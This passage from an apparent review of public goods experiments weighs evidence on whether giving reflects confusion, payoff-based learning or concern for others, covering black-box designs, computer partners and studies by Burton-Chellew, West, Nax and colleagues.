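| Outsiders' choices | 0.492 | 56.0% | Reciprocity | under 1% |
| Random contributions | 0.440 | 52.9% | Conformity | about 10% |
| Unrelated random numbers | 0.322 | 40.8% | Dislike of inequality | about 24% |

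The remaining slope of 0.322 was 65 percent of the original. Katuščák and Miklánek attributed it mainly to confusion and to anchoring, which means being swayed by an irrelevant number. The estimate for conformity was only marginally significant, and the one for reciprocity was practically zero. If Katuščák and Miklánek are right, people who raise their contributions are hardly ever rewarding their partners' good intentions, but some do care about the resulting gap in earnings.

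The slope was even higher, at 0.473, among participants who saw the unrelated numbers first. This counts against the explanation that participants failed to notice that the numbers in the fourth table were meaningless because they had just filled in three sensible ones. Katuščák and Miklánek then ran a second experiment in which 60 people filled in only the standard table and 60 others only the table with unrelated numbers. The new instructions said that the numbers were not connected with the partners' contributions "in any way". The slope was 0.475 for the standard table and 0.282 for the unrelated numbers, or 59 percent as large. Among those who answered every quiz question about the table correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, so the second was 45 percent as large as the first.

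The explanation given to participants seems to matter a good deal. Among people who had not yet seen another table, the slope for unrelated numbers was 40 percent lower with the clearer instructions than with the original ones, although the two experiments took place two years apart. Participants who passed the quiz matched their partners' own choices slightly more than the full sample did. If all matching came from confusion, these participants should have matched less, because they understood the table best. However, the differences between those who passed and those who did not were too imprecise to be conclusive.

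Some participants may have raised their answers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Katuščák and Miklánek used earlier measurements of this effect in other games to estimate that it could explain at most 22 percent of the slope for unrelated numbers.

They also had to assume that the effects of the motives add up. As in Houser and Kurzban's experiment, this assumption fails if one person has two reasons to give the same amount, each enough on its own. If a participant copies any number on the screen and also dislikes inequality, the calculation attributes all of the matching to confusion and anchoring.

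A different problem could make the estimate for dislike of inequality too high. Suppose a participant wrongly believes that matching the group earns them the most. They will match contributions that a computer picked for their partners, but if they understand the instructions, they will not match numbers unrelated to their partners' contributions. Katuščák and Miklánek's calculation would count this difference as dislike of inequality, although it comes from a mistake about the payoffs. Experiments with computer partners avoid this problem, because such a person would match the computers and count as confused.

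The table with unrelated numbers is also not a complete asocial control, because giving still helped three real people. The share of participants who gave the same positive amount in every entry rose from 7.3 percent with random contributions to 17.3 percent with unrelated numbers. Some of them may well have wanted to be fair and settled on a reasonable fixed amount because they had no information about what their partners had given.

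### Matching only when it helps

If people match because they don't understand the payoffs, they should keep matching even when doing so is plainly wasteful. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested this with 148 participants at the University of East Anglia, who filled in tables for four games with human partners.

One game was the standard one, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. In the other three, the value of a kept token varied, so that even a selfish person should give something. In the simplest of these, the least valuable token was worth 1 penny if kept, and each further token was worth 6 pence more, up to £1.15. A token in the fund paid every member 40 pence. The seventh token was worth 37 pence if kept and the eighth 43 pence, so participants earned most by giving exactly seven tokens, whatever the others did.

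This lets researchers distinguish informed matching from blind matching. If the others give 3 tokens on average, a person who matches them keeps 4 tokens that would have earned more in the fund for everyone, including that person. If the others give 12, matching them costs the giver money but raises the group's total earnings.

In the standard game, 27 percent of participants matched the others almost one for one. Fallucchi and colleagues called them strong conditional cooperators. In the game just described, the most typical of them gave about seven tokens whenever the others gave less than seven, and matched the others above that. In another game, the most profitable contribution fell from nine tokens to two as the others gave more. There the typical strong conditional cooperator gave less as the others' average rose towards seven, then more as it rose further. Only four of the 148 participants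 systematically gave wastefully little in all three new games.

Confusion does not easily explain this pattern. These participants found the most profitable contribution when the others gave little, and chose to give more than that when the others gave a lot. They also were not simply raising their answers from one entry to the next because they thought the table was meant to be filled in that way, since in one game they lowered their answers before raising them.

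Fallucchi and colleagues also doubt that these participants were trying to equalize earnings. People who dislike being behind should hesitate to give seven tokens when the others give three. The researchers prefer an explanation based on a social norm, in which people feel bad about giving less than others but not about giving more. If $g$ is the person's own contribution and $\bar g$ the others' average, such a person tries to maximize

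$$U = \text{earnings} - \rho\,(\bar g - g)^2 \quad \text{when } g < \bar g$$

and simply maximizes earnings otherwise. The number $\rho$ measures how much falling short of the norm bothers them. In the standard game, giving one token less than the others saves 0.6 and costs $\rho$ in discomfort, so people match if $\rho$ is above about 0.6.

A person who minds being ahead of others, but does not mind being behind, could fill in much the same tables. The usual model of inequality aversion excludes such a person because it assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. The experiment is therefore better evidence against confusion than against every kind of concern for fair shares. It is also unclear whether these participants were thinking about the group's welfare when they avoided wasteful matching, because it would have cost them money too.

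The result applies to only some of the people researchers usually call conditional cooperators. By a criterion close to the one used in Zurich, 53 percent of the participants were conditional cooperators in the standard game, about twice the share who matched almost one for one. A further 22 percent typically gave about half as much as the others, and their behaviour in the new games was more varied and often closer to selfish. Another 16 percent gave about half their tokens regardless of the game or the others' contributions. They spent an average of 201 seconds on the control questions, compared with about 115 for the other main types, so confused people may be more inclined to split their tokens evenly than to match.

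The screens in this experiment also showed what each token would pay if kept and if given, which probably prevented some mistakes. Among people whose tables contained only zeros, 6 percent gave something in their single contribution, compared with 22 percent in three earlier studies. The share of strong conditional cooperators was 27 percent, compared with 34 percent in those studies, a difference that could be due to chance.

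Fallucchi and colleagues did not use computer partners, so we can't tell from their results how many of the strong conditional cooperators would also have matched a machine. Someone might follow a norm of not giving less than others while knowing exactly what it costs them. Such a person might match a computer because they apply the norm too widely, so the Lausanne researchers' "confused or irrational" group could include people who understood the payoffs.

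## Hiding the other players: the black box

A computer partner still looks like a group member because participants see its contribution on their screens, so somebody who habitually matches what others give can keep doing so. Burton-Chellew and West note that critics can also dispute experiments with computers because people might feel moved to help even a program. In the black box, which they introduced in 2013, participants see no partners. They put coins into a device and get coins back.

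### Coins in, coins out

*Learning in a Black Box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the instructions given to participants. Each participant sits at a computer and receives 40 virtual coins, worth 0.15 pence each. They can keep the coins or put some or all of them into the box, which then pays out coins. Participants are told that a mathematical function with a random component determines the payout, so the same input may produce a different output next time. The output may be larger or smaller than the input but never negative, and the box may pay something even to a person who puts in nothing.

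A participant plays 20 rounds with the same box and gets 40 new coins each time. After each round, they learn what they put in and what they earned. They then play 20 more rounds with a new box, which may or may not work like the old one.

Without telling the participants, the experimenter runs a normal public goods game. The computer sorts the people in the room into groups of four, treats their inputs as contributions, multiplies the total and pays each member a quarter of the result. Suppose the multiplier is 1.6, a participant puts in 10 coins, and the three others put in 0, 20 and 30. The 60 coins become 96, and the participant's box pays out 24. In the next round, the participant again puts in 10, but the others put in 0, 5 and 10, so the box pays out 10. In each round, only 4 of the coins paid out came from the participant's own input, and the rest came from the other three people's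 contributions.

Participants in this position cannot be generous, return a favour or worry about doing less than their share. They may still put coins in because they hope to earn more, want to see what happens or enjoy a gamble. In a later experiment, Burton-Chellew and West asked 216 participants what they thought the study was about. At most five mentioned anything social, so the method evidently hides the group, but 123 wrote that the study was about risk, gambling or investing.

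### The 2013 experiment

Burton-Chellew and West ran their original experiment in Oxford with 236 people in 16 sessions. The participants were not all students, and the laboratory excluded anyone who had listed an earlier public goods experiment. Everyone played four games of 20 rounds, with 40 units to divide in each round. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so participants had little reason to give strategically.

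Two of each person's four games were black boxes. The other two were open games, in which the participant knew the rules and knew that other people were playing. The information in the open games differed between sessions:

| Version | Participants | What they knew in advance | What they saw after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 236 | That a box would convert coins by an unknown function | Their own input and earnings |
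| Standard | 116 | The full rules of the public goods game | Also the contributions in their group |
| Enhanced | 120 | The full rules of the public goods game | Also the earnings of the other group members |

Each person played two black box games and two open games. In one game of each kind, the multiplier was 1.6 (an MPCR of 0.4), so keeping everything earned the most. In the other two games, it was 6.4, so giving everything earned the most.

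When participants earned the most by keeping everything, their giving declined similarly in the black box and the standard game. According to a later summary by Burton-Chellew and West, participants started by giving around 40 to 50 percent of their endowment and gradually came down to about 15 percent. By the last round, most people in both versions gave nothing, but about 4 percent still gave everything. Because about as many people did this with the black box, it is harder to interpret giving everything to the end of a standard game as committed altruism.

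Participants in the enhanced version gave less than those in the standard version. Anyone who understands the game can already work out the others' earnings from their contributions, so displaying those earnings should not have changed how much such participants gave. Burton-Chellew and West took the difference as a sign that many participants had not understood the game. In their view, the earnings figures helped participants see that those who gave least earned most.

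The drop also counts against a simple form of altruism. The enhanced screen listed what every member got back from the fund, so an altruist who had overlooked the benefits to others should have responded by giving more. The drop is weaker evidence against a wish for fair shares, because the screen also made it obvious who had kept their money and come out ahead, and a fair-minded person who sees this may well stop giving. Andreoni's rank-feedback condition didn't rule out this explanation either.

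The order of the games matters because people who have just played a public goods game may recognize another one. In eight of the sessions, 124 people played the black boxes first and the open games afterwards. The other 112 played the open games first, then learned that a new, separate experiment was starting in which they would see only their own earnings. Nax and colleagues call this version a "grey box", because some participants may have guessed that it contained the game they had just played. Average inputs differed between the black and grey boxes, and participants in the grey box more often repeated their previous choice. The 124 people who played the black boxes first therefore come closest to having no social information.

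Nax and colleagues report that, with the lower multiplier, these 124 people reduced their inputs by 0.6 coins per round on average, which adds up to a fall of roughly 11 coins out of 40 over the game. Trial and error alone was evidently enough to lower inputs this much.

Bayer and colleagues had run a very similar hidden game in Adelaide, but choices there fell much less than contributions did in the ordinary game. So the close match in Oxford between behaviour with and without knowledge of the group does not hold for every way of hiding a public goods game. Nax and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in what participants were confused about may explain the different averages.

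### When giving pays the giver

With a multiplier of 6.4, each coin in the fund pays every member, including the person who gave it, 1.6 coins. A participant who gives all 40 coins gets 64 back from their own contribution alone. If all four members give everything, they earn 256 each. A member who keeps all 40 coins while the other three give everything earns 232.

Under the usual explanations of giving, somebody who understands these payoffs should give 40 coins, whether they want money, want to help the others, enjoy giving, or want the group as a whole to do well. Yet people who have read the full rules hold some of their money back. Contributions in ten games of this kind started at an average of 66 percent.

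The result is useful because mistakes can only lower giving in this game, whereas they can only raise it in the ordinary game. Participants who are unsure what to do and give a middling amount in both games will seem too stingy in this one and too generous in the ordinary one.

Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew, Ross-Gillespie and West had found this pattern in an earlier experiment, whose abstract appears in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*. Their participants gave more when giving everything paid best, but they still held some back. The researchers concluded that neither selfishness nor concern for others could explain this, and proposed that people psychologically resist extreme choices, whether giving nothing or giving everything.

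The abstract also mentions that participants still saw the other members of their group as competitors, which could also explain the shortfall. Each coin kept costs its owner 0.6 coins but improves their position relative to the others by a whole coin, so a member who keeps everything while the others give everything earns 24 coins less than they could have but ends up 40 coins ahead of everyone else. Anyone willing to make that trade should hold back, even if they understand the game perfectly.

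A person who cares about fairness might make the same trade. If they expect the others to give only 25 coins, they would earn less than the others by giving 40. They will stop at 25 if falling one coin behind bothers them more than gaining 0.6 coins pleases them. So results from games in which giving pays are evidence against the idea that participants understand the payoffs and are purely selfish or purely kind, but not against the idea that they understand the payoffs and strongly dislike earning less than others.

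People hold back 34 percent of their endowment at the start of these games and give 49 percent at the start of ordinary ones. If errors were equally large in both directions, they would account for roughly two thirds of initial giving in ordinary games. But envy may add to the 34 percent shortfall, and the right answer may be easier to see in one game than in the other. Palfrey and Prisbrey's participants almost always gave when giving was profitable, which suggests that the shortfall depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the game.

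Participants give slightly more as these games go on. In the black box with the higher multiplier, the 124 people who began with the box raised their inputs by an average of only 0.2 coins a round. Burton-Chellew and West suggest two reasons for the slow rise. First, participants have trouble noticing what they earn from their own coins because it is small compared with what they receive from the rest of the group. Second, giving always makes a profit, and people may notice a loss more readily than a profit that could have been larger. The worst possible choice costs 24 coins a round in both versions, but only in the ordinary game can a participant feel that they have lost money by putting it in the box.

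### What equal averages can show

The black box provides a baseline for how much people give when they are trying to earn money but do not know how. In Oxford, people gave about as much in the black box as in the standard game, so concern for others is not needed to produce the usual level of giving or its decline. Researchers had often used a baseline of zero, arguing that concern for others must exist because selfish people who understood the game would give nothing.

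Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similarity did not confirm that participants in the standard game were learning from their earnings. But they argue that anyone who rejects self-interest as an explanation must now assume that participants understood the open game perfectly and that the similar averages were a coincidence.

This relies too heavily on perfect understanding. Suppose people who know nothing about the payoffs give 45 percent of their coins because they are trying things out, and people who have read the rules would give 20 percent by mistake if they did not care about anyone else. If these informed people actually give 45 percent, social motives account for 25 points of it, even though the averages in the two versions are identical. This only requires participants to understand the open game better than the box, and they almost certainly do. An exact match would still be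 a coincidence, but not an astonishing one when both averages start near the middle of the range and move towards zero.

But instructions can introduce mistakes of their own. Participants in Oxford watched an animated example in which all four players gave 20 of their 40 credits, received 32 back and finished with 52. This was the only example, so they didn't see that a player who kept everything while the others gave 20 would have finished with 64. They could easily have got the impression that giving half was normal and profitable. Participants in the black box saw no such example and still started by giving about the same amount, so the similar starting points could have different causes.

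The comparison also changes several things at once. A person who moves from the standard game to the black box loses the chance to be altruistic or return kindness, and any social norm about shared projects no longer applies. They also lose the payoff rules, the example and all information about what others do. Some of these changes should lower giving and others may raise it. When the average stays the same, researchers cannot tell whether none of the changes mattered or they cancelled out. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, acknowledge that critics could object to both black boxes and computer partners because neither is the game it is meant to explain.

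Using computer partners changes less than using a black box, because participants still receive the rules. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, giving to computers fell much as inputs to the black box did. This might mean that reading the rules does little to reduce mistaken giving. But Ferraro and Vossler's participants gave their virtual players much less, and the games differed in length, MPCR and many other ways. To find out what effect the rules have, researchers would have to randomly assign people in the same experiment to a black box, computer partners or human partners.

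When the 2013 results came out, the economist Herbert Gintis told Live Science that they did not rule out social norms of generosity. He said the study had shown only that learning more about strangers' donations does not change how people behave. He added that people usually give more if they know the money will help flood victims in Bangladesh, for example, and would give nothing to buy extra cigarettes for a violent criminal. These examples show that many people care where their money goes, but that concern may not explain what they give to three anonymous strangers in a laboratory, who are no needier than they are.

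Burton-Chellew told Live Science that the study raised a question about "how much these economic games capture reality". This doubt about the method is easier to defend than the claim that people lack concern for others. If people who cannot know that they are helping anyone produce the usual curve, the curve alone is poor evidence of what people in the ordinary game want.

### Simulated players behind the box

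In the original black box, participants affect one another without knowing it. When three members of a group learn to put in less, the fourth gets less back, however much they contribute. A person who has put in 10 coins every round may see their earnings shrink and wrongly conclude that their own contributions are the cause. This makes it hard to tell how much each person learned from their own choices and how much the others influenced them. Nax (2023), in *The “Black Box” Method for Experimental Economics*, calls this the reflection problem, which arises whenever people influence a group that also influences them.

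It also makes the experiment less informative for its size. Twelve people who affect one another's results provide one independent observation, not twelve.

Burton-Chellew and West solved both problems in 2022 by replacing the hidden people with computer programs. Participants still saw only a box, but the other contributions now came from programs that each chose a random whole number from 0 to 20 every round. The researchers compared 130 people who played with these programs for 16 rounds with 216 people who had played with hidden people a year earlier. They used three boxes that differed in group size and MPCR. Afterwards they asked participants whether there was a best number to put in and, if so, what it was.

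These were the averages, in coins out of 20:

| Group size and MPCR | Last input, hidden people | Last input, hidden programs | Believed best input, hidden people | Believed best input, hidden programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 members, 0.8 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 12 members, 0.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

None of the differences between hidden people and hidden programs was statistically significant, including those in how fast inputs fell. Burton-Chellew and West concluded that researchers can use either method.

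The evidence for this is weaker than three matching comparisons suggest. In the boxes with a high MPCR or a large group, participants had learned almost nothing after 16 rounds and were still putting in about half their coins. People who have learned so little will behave much the same whether the box hides people or programs. The most informative comparison is in the small group with the low MPCR, where participants did learn. Their last input was more than 50% higher with programs than with people. Going by the standard errors, the true difference could be anything from about zero to almost 4 coins out of 20. Participants' beliefs about the best input differed in the same direction, and Burton-Chellew and West caution that results in the two versions might have diverged in a longer game.

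The box with hidden people may have become easier to figure out over time, because people learn and put in less as the game goes on. Towards the end, a participant whose two hidden partners each gave 3 coins received only 2.4 coins from them, and could see fairly clearly what became of their own input. The programs did not learn and kept giving 10 coins each on average, so a participant paired with two of them still received about 8 coins from them, with large swings from round to round.

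The people who played with hidden humans were also mostly students, while those who played with programs ranged in age from 18 to 81 and averaged 32. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so age or experience could have hidden a real difference or created a false one.

Even so, the computerised version has practical advantages. In groups of twelve, 72 people playing with hidden humans had provided only six independent observations, whereas 40 people playing with programs provided 40. Large groups also cost less to study, because nobody has to pay the simulated members. Researchers can also choose how the programs behave, and could, for example, have them repeat a real group's contributions round by round, as Ferraro and Vossler's virtual players did. A participant with the box and a participant in the open game would then receive the same amounts from the rest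 of the group throughout the experiment.

### Is it deception to leave the others out?

People in the original black box changed the earnings of others in the room without knowing it. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, counts the rule against deception among the central principles of experimental economics, and re-examines where these principles came from and how well they hold up. The usual argument for the rule is that if economists lie to participants, people will stop believing instructions and later experiments will suffer. The rule is especially important for research on confusion, because an experiment with computer partners is worthless if participants don't believe that the partners are computers.

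Economists usually distinguish between saying something false and leaving something out. Nearly every experiment leaves something out, if only its hypothesis. Burton-Chellew and West treat the black box as a permissible omission. They acknowledge that they did not fully inform participants that their inputs would benefit others, but maintain that they "did not lie to them". The Oxford laboratory forbids deception, and its ethics committee approved their later black-box experiment.

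The instructions come closest to being false where they mention chance. In the 2013 experiment, the computer regrouped participants at random after every round, so chance did help determine what the box paid out. In the later experiment, participants stayed in the same groups, but the instructions still described the box as having a "chance" component, which consisted entirely of what other people chose to put in. Participants could not have predicted this component, so the description was accurate for practical purposes, but someone who found out afterwards might feel misled. While the computer waited for everyone to finish, the screen displayed "Calculating…", which made it harder to guess that other people were involved.

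Hiding the other players did little material harm, because any coin one person put in raised the others' earnings. But participants could not decide whether they wanted to help, and a generous person might have cared about that. They also could not consent to affecting others, because they did not know they were doing so.

The computerised black box avoids most of these objections. The simulated players choose their numbers at random, so the box's output really does depend on chance, and the participant's choices don't affect anyone else's earnings.

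## How participants learn from their own earnings

*The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) discusses two reasons why giving may decline. Self-interested participants may learn what pays, or fair-minded ones may give up on their groups. Payoff-based learning is a specific version of the first explanation. A participant tries an amount, sees what they earned, then keeps or changes the amount depending on whether their earnings went up or down. They don't need to know the rules or care what anyone else receives.

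Somebody who learns this way can easily look like a conditional cooperator. Suppose a participant gives 10 tokens in two successive rounds, and the other members give less in the second. The participant's earnings fall even though their choice has not changed. If they react by giving less, their giving will appear to follow the others'. In the black box, participants do not know that anyone else is involved, so researchers can study the response to earnings separately from any reaction to other people.

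### Searching after a fall in earnings

Nax and colleagues looked for five patterns in the Oxford black-box data. They took most of them from existing models of trial and error, including one of how bees forage. A bee searches close by as long as the nectar holds steady or increases, and flies far away when it drops. In the black box, the equivalent is a person who makes small changes while earnings hold up and large ones after they fall. These are the five patterns:

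- Asymmetric inertia: people are less likely to repeat their last input after their earnings fall.
- Asymmetric breadth: when people do change their input, they change it by more after a fall.
- Asymmetric volatility: the changes also vary more after a fall. This is separate from breadth, because people could all make large changes of about the same size.
- Reversion: people who have tried a new amount are more likely to go back to the old one if their earnings fell.
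- Directional bias: people who have just raised their input choose a higher amount next time if their earnings held up than if they fell. People who have just lowered it do the opposite.

The main test used the 124 people who played with the black box before any open game. The figures combine results from two boxes, one where keeping the coins earned the most and one where contributing them all did.

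| | After earnings fell | After earnings rose or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the last input | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
| Standard deviation of changes | 15.6 coins | 13.6 coins |
| Went back to the old amount after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |
| Average next change after raising the input | −6.5 coins | −1.6 coins |
| Average next change after lowering the input | +5.5 coins | +2.5 coins |

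All of these differences were statistically significant, but most were modest. Participants had 40 coins a round and usually changed their input by about a quarter of that, whether or not their last choice had gone well. The last two rows also show that they tended to reverse direction. Even when they raised their input and their earnings did not fall, they lowered it slightly the next time, on average. Reversals were smaller after a success, but participants still did not usually continue in the same direction.

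Participants also reacted to changes in earnings that they had not caused. When someone put in the same amount twice, their earnings could change only because of the hidden players. A fall in earnings still made them 13 percent more likely to change their input than a rise did. This is sensible for someone who doesn't know how the box works, but it means much of their searching is a response to chance.

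### The same patterns when people know the rules

Nax and colleagues found similar but weaker patterns in the open games, where participants had read the rules and saw what others gave. After controlling for differences between individuals and sessions, changes were 1.4 coins larger after a fall in earnings, compared with 2.3 coins in the black box. The part of the directional bias that follows a decrease in input practically disappeared. In the black box, people who had lowered their input chose about 3 coins less next time if their earnings had held up than if their earnings had fallen. In the open games, the difference was half a coin and not statistically significant.

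Nax and colleagues suggest that some participants continue to act as if they were inside a black box. That may be true, but in an open game, earnings often fall because the others gave less. A person who wants fair shares may also change their contribution in response, so the patterns don't identify the motive.

In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared the competing explanations directly. They fitted several rules to individual choices in the Oxford games:

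- Under an own-income rule, participants move their contribution in the direction that has earned them more.
- Under a prosocial rule, they also take the other members' earnings into account. The data determine how much weight these earnings get, and the weight can be negative, which would mean spite.
- Under conditional cooperation, they respond to what the others contributed.

The own-income rule explained behaviour best. Participants who saw only the others' contributions responded somewhat to them, but those who also saw the others' earnings did not. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West concluded that any social preferences participants had were more antisocial than prosocial.

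Anyone who understood the game would have learned nothing new from the additional figures, so seeing them should not have made conditional cooperation disappear. Burton-Chellew and West therefore think that participants were using other people's contributions as hints about how to earn more, and stopped needing hints when they could see who was earning the most. The result counts against a stable wish to match others. It is weaker evidence against wishes for fair shares in general, because the computer reshuffled the groups every round. A fair-minded person had no reason to retaliate against the next group and could use past contributions only to guess what new partners would do.

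### Why some games are harder to learn

Participants can learn from their earnings only if they can see that they earn less when they give more. How easily they can see this depends on group size and the marginal per capita return (MPCR).

Let $c$ be a participant's own contribution and $S$ the total contribution of the $N-1$ others. With an endowment $E$ and an MPCR of $m$, the participant earns

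$$\pi = E - (1-m)\,c + m\,S$$

Suppose that all members' contributions vary independently and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the participant's contribution and earnings is then $-(1-m)\sigma^2$, because the others' contributions are unrelated to their own. The variance of their earnings is $\left[(1-m)^2 + m^2(N-1)\right]\sigma^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

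$$r = -\frac{1-m}{\sqrt{(1-m)^2 + m^2(N-1)}}$$

When the correlation between a participant's giving and earnings is −1, earnings fall every time the participant gives more. When it is near zero, the cost of giving is hard to notice among the changes in earnings caused by other people. A larger group brings the correlation closer to zero by adding people whose choices vary. A higher marginal per capita return (MPCR) also brings it closer to zero, because giving costs less and the others' choices affect earnings more.

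Burton-Chellew and West used a simpler measure that they call influence. It is the most a participant can lose by giving, as a share of the whole range of earnings they could receive:

$$i = \frac{(1-m)}{(1-m) + m(N-1)}$$

Their three black boxes with simulated players closely fit the assumptions behind the correlation formula, because the programs chose their contributions at random. Burton-Chellew and West also ran the two harder boxes for 40 rounds instead of 16, with 46 new participants in each. The last two columns give the average final input out of 20 coins:

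| Group size and MPCR | Correlation | Influence | After 16 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, 0.4 | −0.73 | 43% | 4.7 | not run |
| 12 members, 0.4 | −0.41 | 12% | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 members, 0.8 | −0.17 | 11% | 9.4 | 6.2 |

Participants with the two harder boxes had barely cut their inputs after 16 rounds, but after 40 rounds their inputs had fallen too. When asked for the best amount to put in, participants named 4.0 coins on average in the large group and 3.5 in the small group with the high MPCR, compared with 8.0 and 8.9 after the short games. So a stable average over ten or twenty rounds doesn't prove that people have decided to cooperate, because they may not have had enough time to learn.

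The correlation formula predicts a large difference between the two harder boxes, but participants did not show one. A statistician who put in random amounts would need roughly 6 rounds in the easiest box, 22 in the large group and 130 in the small group with the high MPCR before the estimated cost of giving was twice its standard error. Yet participants' final inputs in those two harder boxes were only 0.8 coins apart, well within the margin of error.

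Perhaps participants notice losses more than correlations. Someone who put in all 20 coins got back 52 on average in the large group and 32 with the high MPCR, so putting coins in seemed profitable in both boxes. In the easiest box, they got back 16 and could see that they had lost money.

Inputs also fell surprisingly far in 40 rounds with the high MPCR, given that a random search would need 130 to find the answer. Some participants may have searched more efficiently, since somebody who put in only 0 or 20 coins could find it in a little under 50 rounds. Others may have become cautious, because only the coins they kept had a certain return. The black box would then measure a preference for certainty as well as learning, and researchers would overestimate how much people learn from their earnings.

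### The decline in 237 published games

If participants in ordinary games also learn from their earnings, giving should fall faster where the correlation is stronger. Burton-Chellew and West tested this on 237 published games, with groups of 2 to 100 people and MPCRs from 0.02 to 0.8. They left out games with punishment, rewards or communication, and controlled for game length, how groups were formed and what information participants received.

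Giving fell more slowly in larger groups and at higher MPCRs, as the learning explanation predicts. Influence predicted the rate of decline better than group size and MPCR did as separate variables. The correlation between contributions and earnings, which Burton-Chellew and West estimated by simulation, predicted the rate better still. Their estimate implies that changing the correlation from −0.17 to −0.73 would speed up the decline by about 1.4 percentage points a round, which is large compared with the average decline of 2.4 points a round.

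The relationship appeared in the 210 games in which participants did not see their partners' earnings. Influence made no significant difference in the 27 games in which they did. This also fits the learning explanation, because participants who can compare earnings do not have to rely on their own results to learn what giving costs them.

Burton-Chellew and West compared their model with several based on concern for others. If people want to equalize contributions or earnings in absolute terms, neither group size nor the MPCR should change how fast contributions decline, so the results count against that explanation. Other models assumed that generous people are slower to give up when giving does more good, measured by the size of the group, the gain per person or the total gain to others. None of these predicted the decline as well as the learning models. They also searched all 14 combinations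 of group size, MPCR and round for the best alternative model, and the best one contained the same two effects that the learning explanation predicts.

But they left out one plausible kind of generosity, in which people weigh the cost of giving against the benefit to others and give up sooner when it costs a lot to help others a little. Each unit given costs the giver $1-m$ and brings the others a total of $m(N-1)$. Influence is the first amount divided by the sum of the two, so it depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit. When influence is high, learning is easier, but giving also costs more relative to the benefit. A fast decline in such games could therefore come from self-interested people learning or from generous people giving up.

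Two results favour learning. In the black box, where generosity played no part, inputs also fell faster when influence was higher. The simulated correlation, which is not just a restatement of the cost of generosity, predicted the decline better than influence did. However, the 237 games came from different laboratories and differed in many ways, and the analysis used average contributions rather than individual choices. The analysis supports learning as a cause of the decline but cannot determine how much of the decline comes from generous people who stopped giving.

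### Separating earnings from information about others

In most repeated games, participants see both what they earned and what the others gave, so it is hard to tell which they are reacting to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two. They gave 616 people in Lausanne the full rules and randomly assigned them to groups of four that stayed together for nine rounds, with an MPCR of 0.4. The groups differed only in what members saw after each round:

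| Information after each round | Groups | Change in giving per round | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about −1.0 points | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | −1.9 points | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 points | 65% |

Giving fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only the others' contributions. It fell faster in the first group, by 1.7 percentage points a round (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7).

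Adding earnings to information about contributions sped up the decline by 1.5 points a round. Participants who saw only their earnings could have worked out how much the others had given in total and reacted to that. But if that were the explanation, adding earnings should have made no difference, because anyone who understands the game can calculate one from the other. Strategic cooperation doesn't explain the faster decline either. People might keep giving to set an example when others can see their contributions, but they could do that equally well in the groups that saw both.

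Participants here saw only their own earnings, so the display is less likely to have drawn attention to unfairness than in the earlier Oxford experiment, which showed everyone's earnings. Seeing their own earnings might still have made participants think more about money, even if it taught them nothing new.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested this partly by having everyone play one round with computers before the main game and another after it. Participants knew that the computers chose at random and that nobody else would benefit from what they gave. In the first round, 82 percent gave something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment. In the second, the average was between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the information people had seen, and it fell most among those who had seen their earnings. If participants had stopped giving to people only because those people disappointed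 them, they would have had no reason to give less to computers.

However, they had not learned that giving never increases their own earnings. The lowest average in the second test was 27 percent, while groups that saw their earnings had ended the main game below 20 percent. Many participants apparently gave more to computers than they had just given to people. The computers gave half their tokens on average, far more than human partners were giving by then, so participants may have been matching what they expected their partners to give. If so, part of the decline with people came from participants giving less as others gave less, which payoff-based learning doesn't explain.

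Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment can't rule out a substantial effect of information about others, though they call the effect negligible. Giving fell 0.9 points a round faster with this information than with none, with a confidence interval from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower. Giving also fell when participants saw nothing, and these participants gave 9 percentage points less to computers in the second test. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that these participants used the time to think and reread the instructions.

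At the end, the researchers asked most participants what had motivated them when they played with people. Fifty-four percent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 6 percent chose making more than others. Twenty-eight percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes and 12 percent chose making the group as much money as possible, so two in five said they had been trying to be fair or help the group. Admitting to selfishness is slightly embarrassing, so the true share of selfish players may be higher. But people answered after nine rounds in which most groups had cut back on giving, and they may have described how they ended up playing rather than why they gave at the start.

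### Why the Adelaide experiment gave a different answer

By contrast, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber argued in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2013) that simple learning is too weak to reproduce the usual decline in an ordinary game. They did find a role for trial and error. Nax and colleagues describe the paper's main contribution as a model in which people continue in a direction that led to success and avoid one that led to failure.

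In the last period of their earlier Adelaide experiment, students who did not know that they were in a public goods game still chose 35.7 percent of the maximum on average, more than twice the 16.6 percent that students gave when they knew the rules. Subtracting the first figure from the second would produce a negative estimate of social motives, −19 percentage points. The hidden game therefore does not measure how much people who have read the rules still give out of confusion.

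Here are the rates of decline from the linear estimates, converted to percentage points of the endowment:

| Game, all with groups of four and an MPCR of 0.4 | Decline per round |
|---|---|
| Adelaide, hidden game | 0.9 points |
| Oxford, black box played first | 1.5 points |
| Adelaide, ordinary game | 2.2 points |

The correlation formula gives −0.65 for all three, so differences in group size or MPCR cannot explain the gap between the two hidden games.

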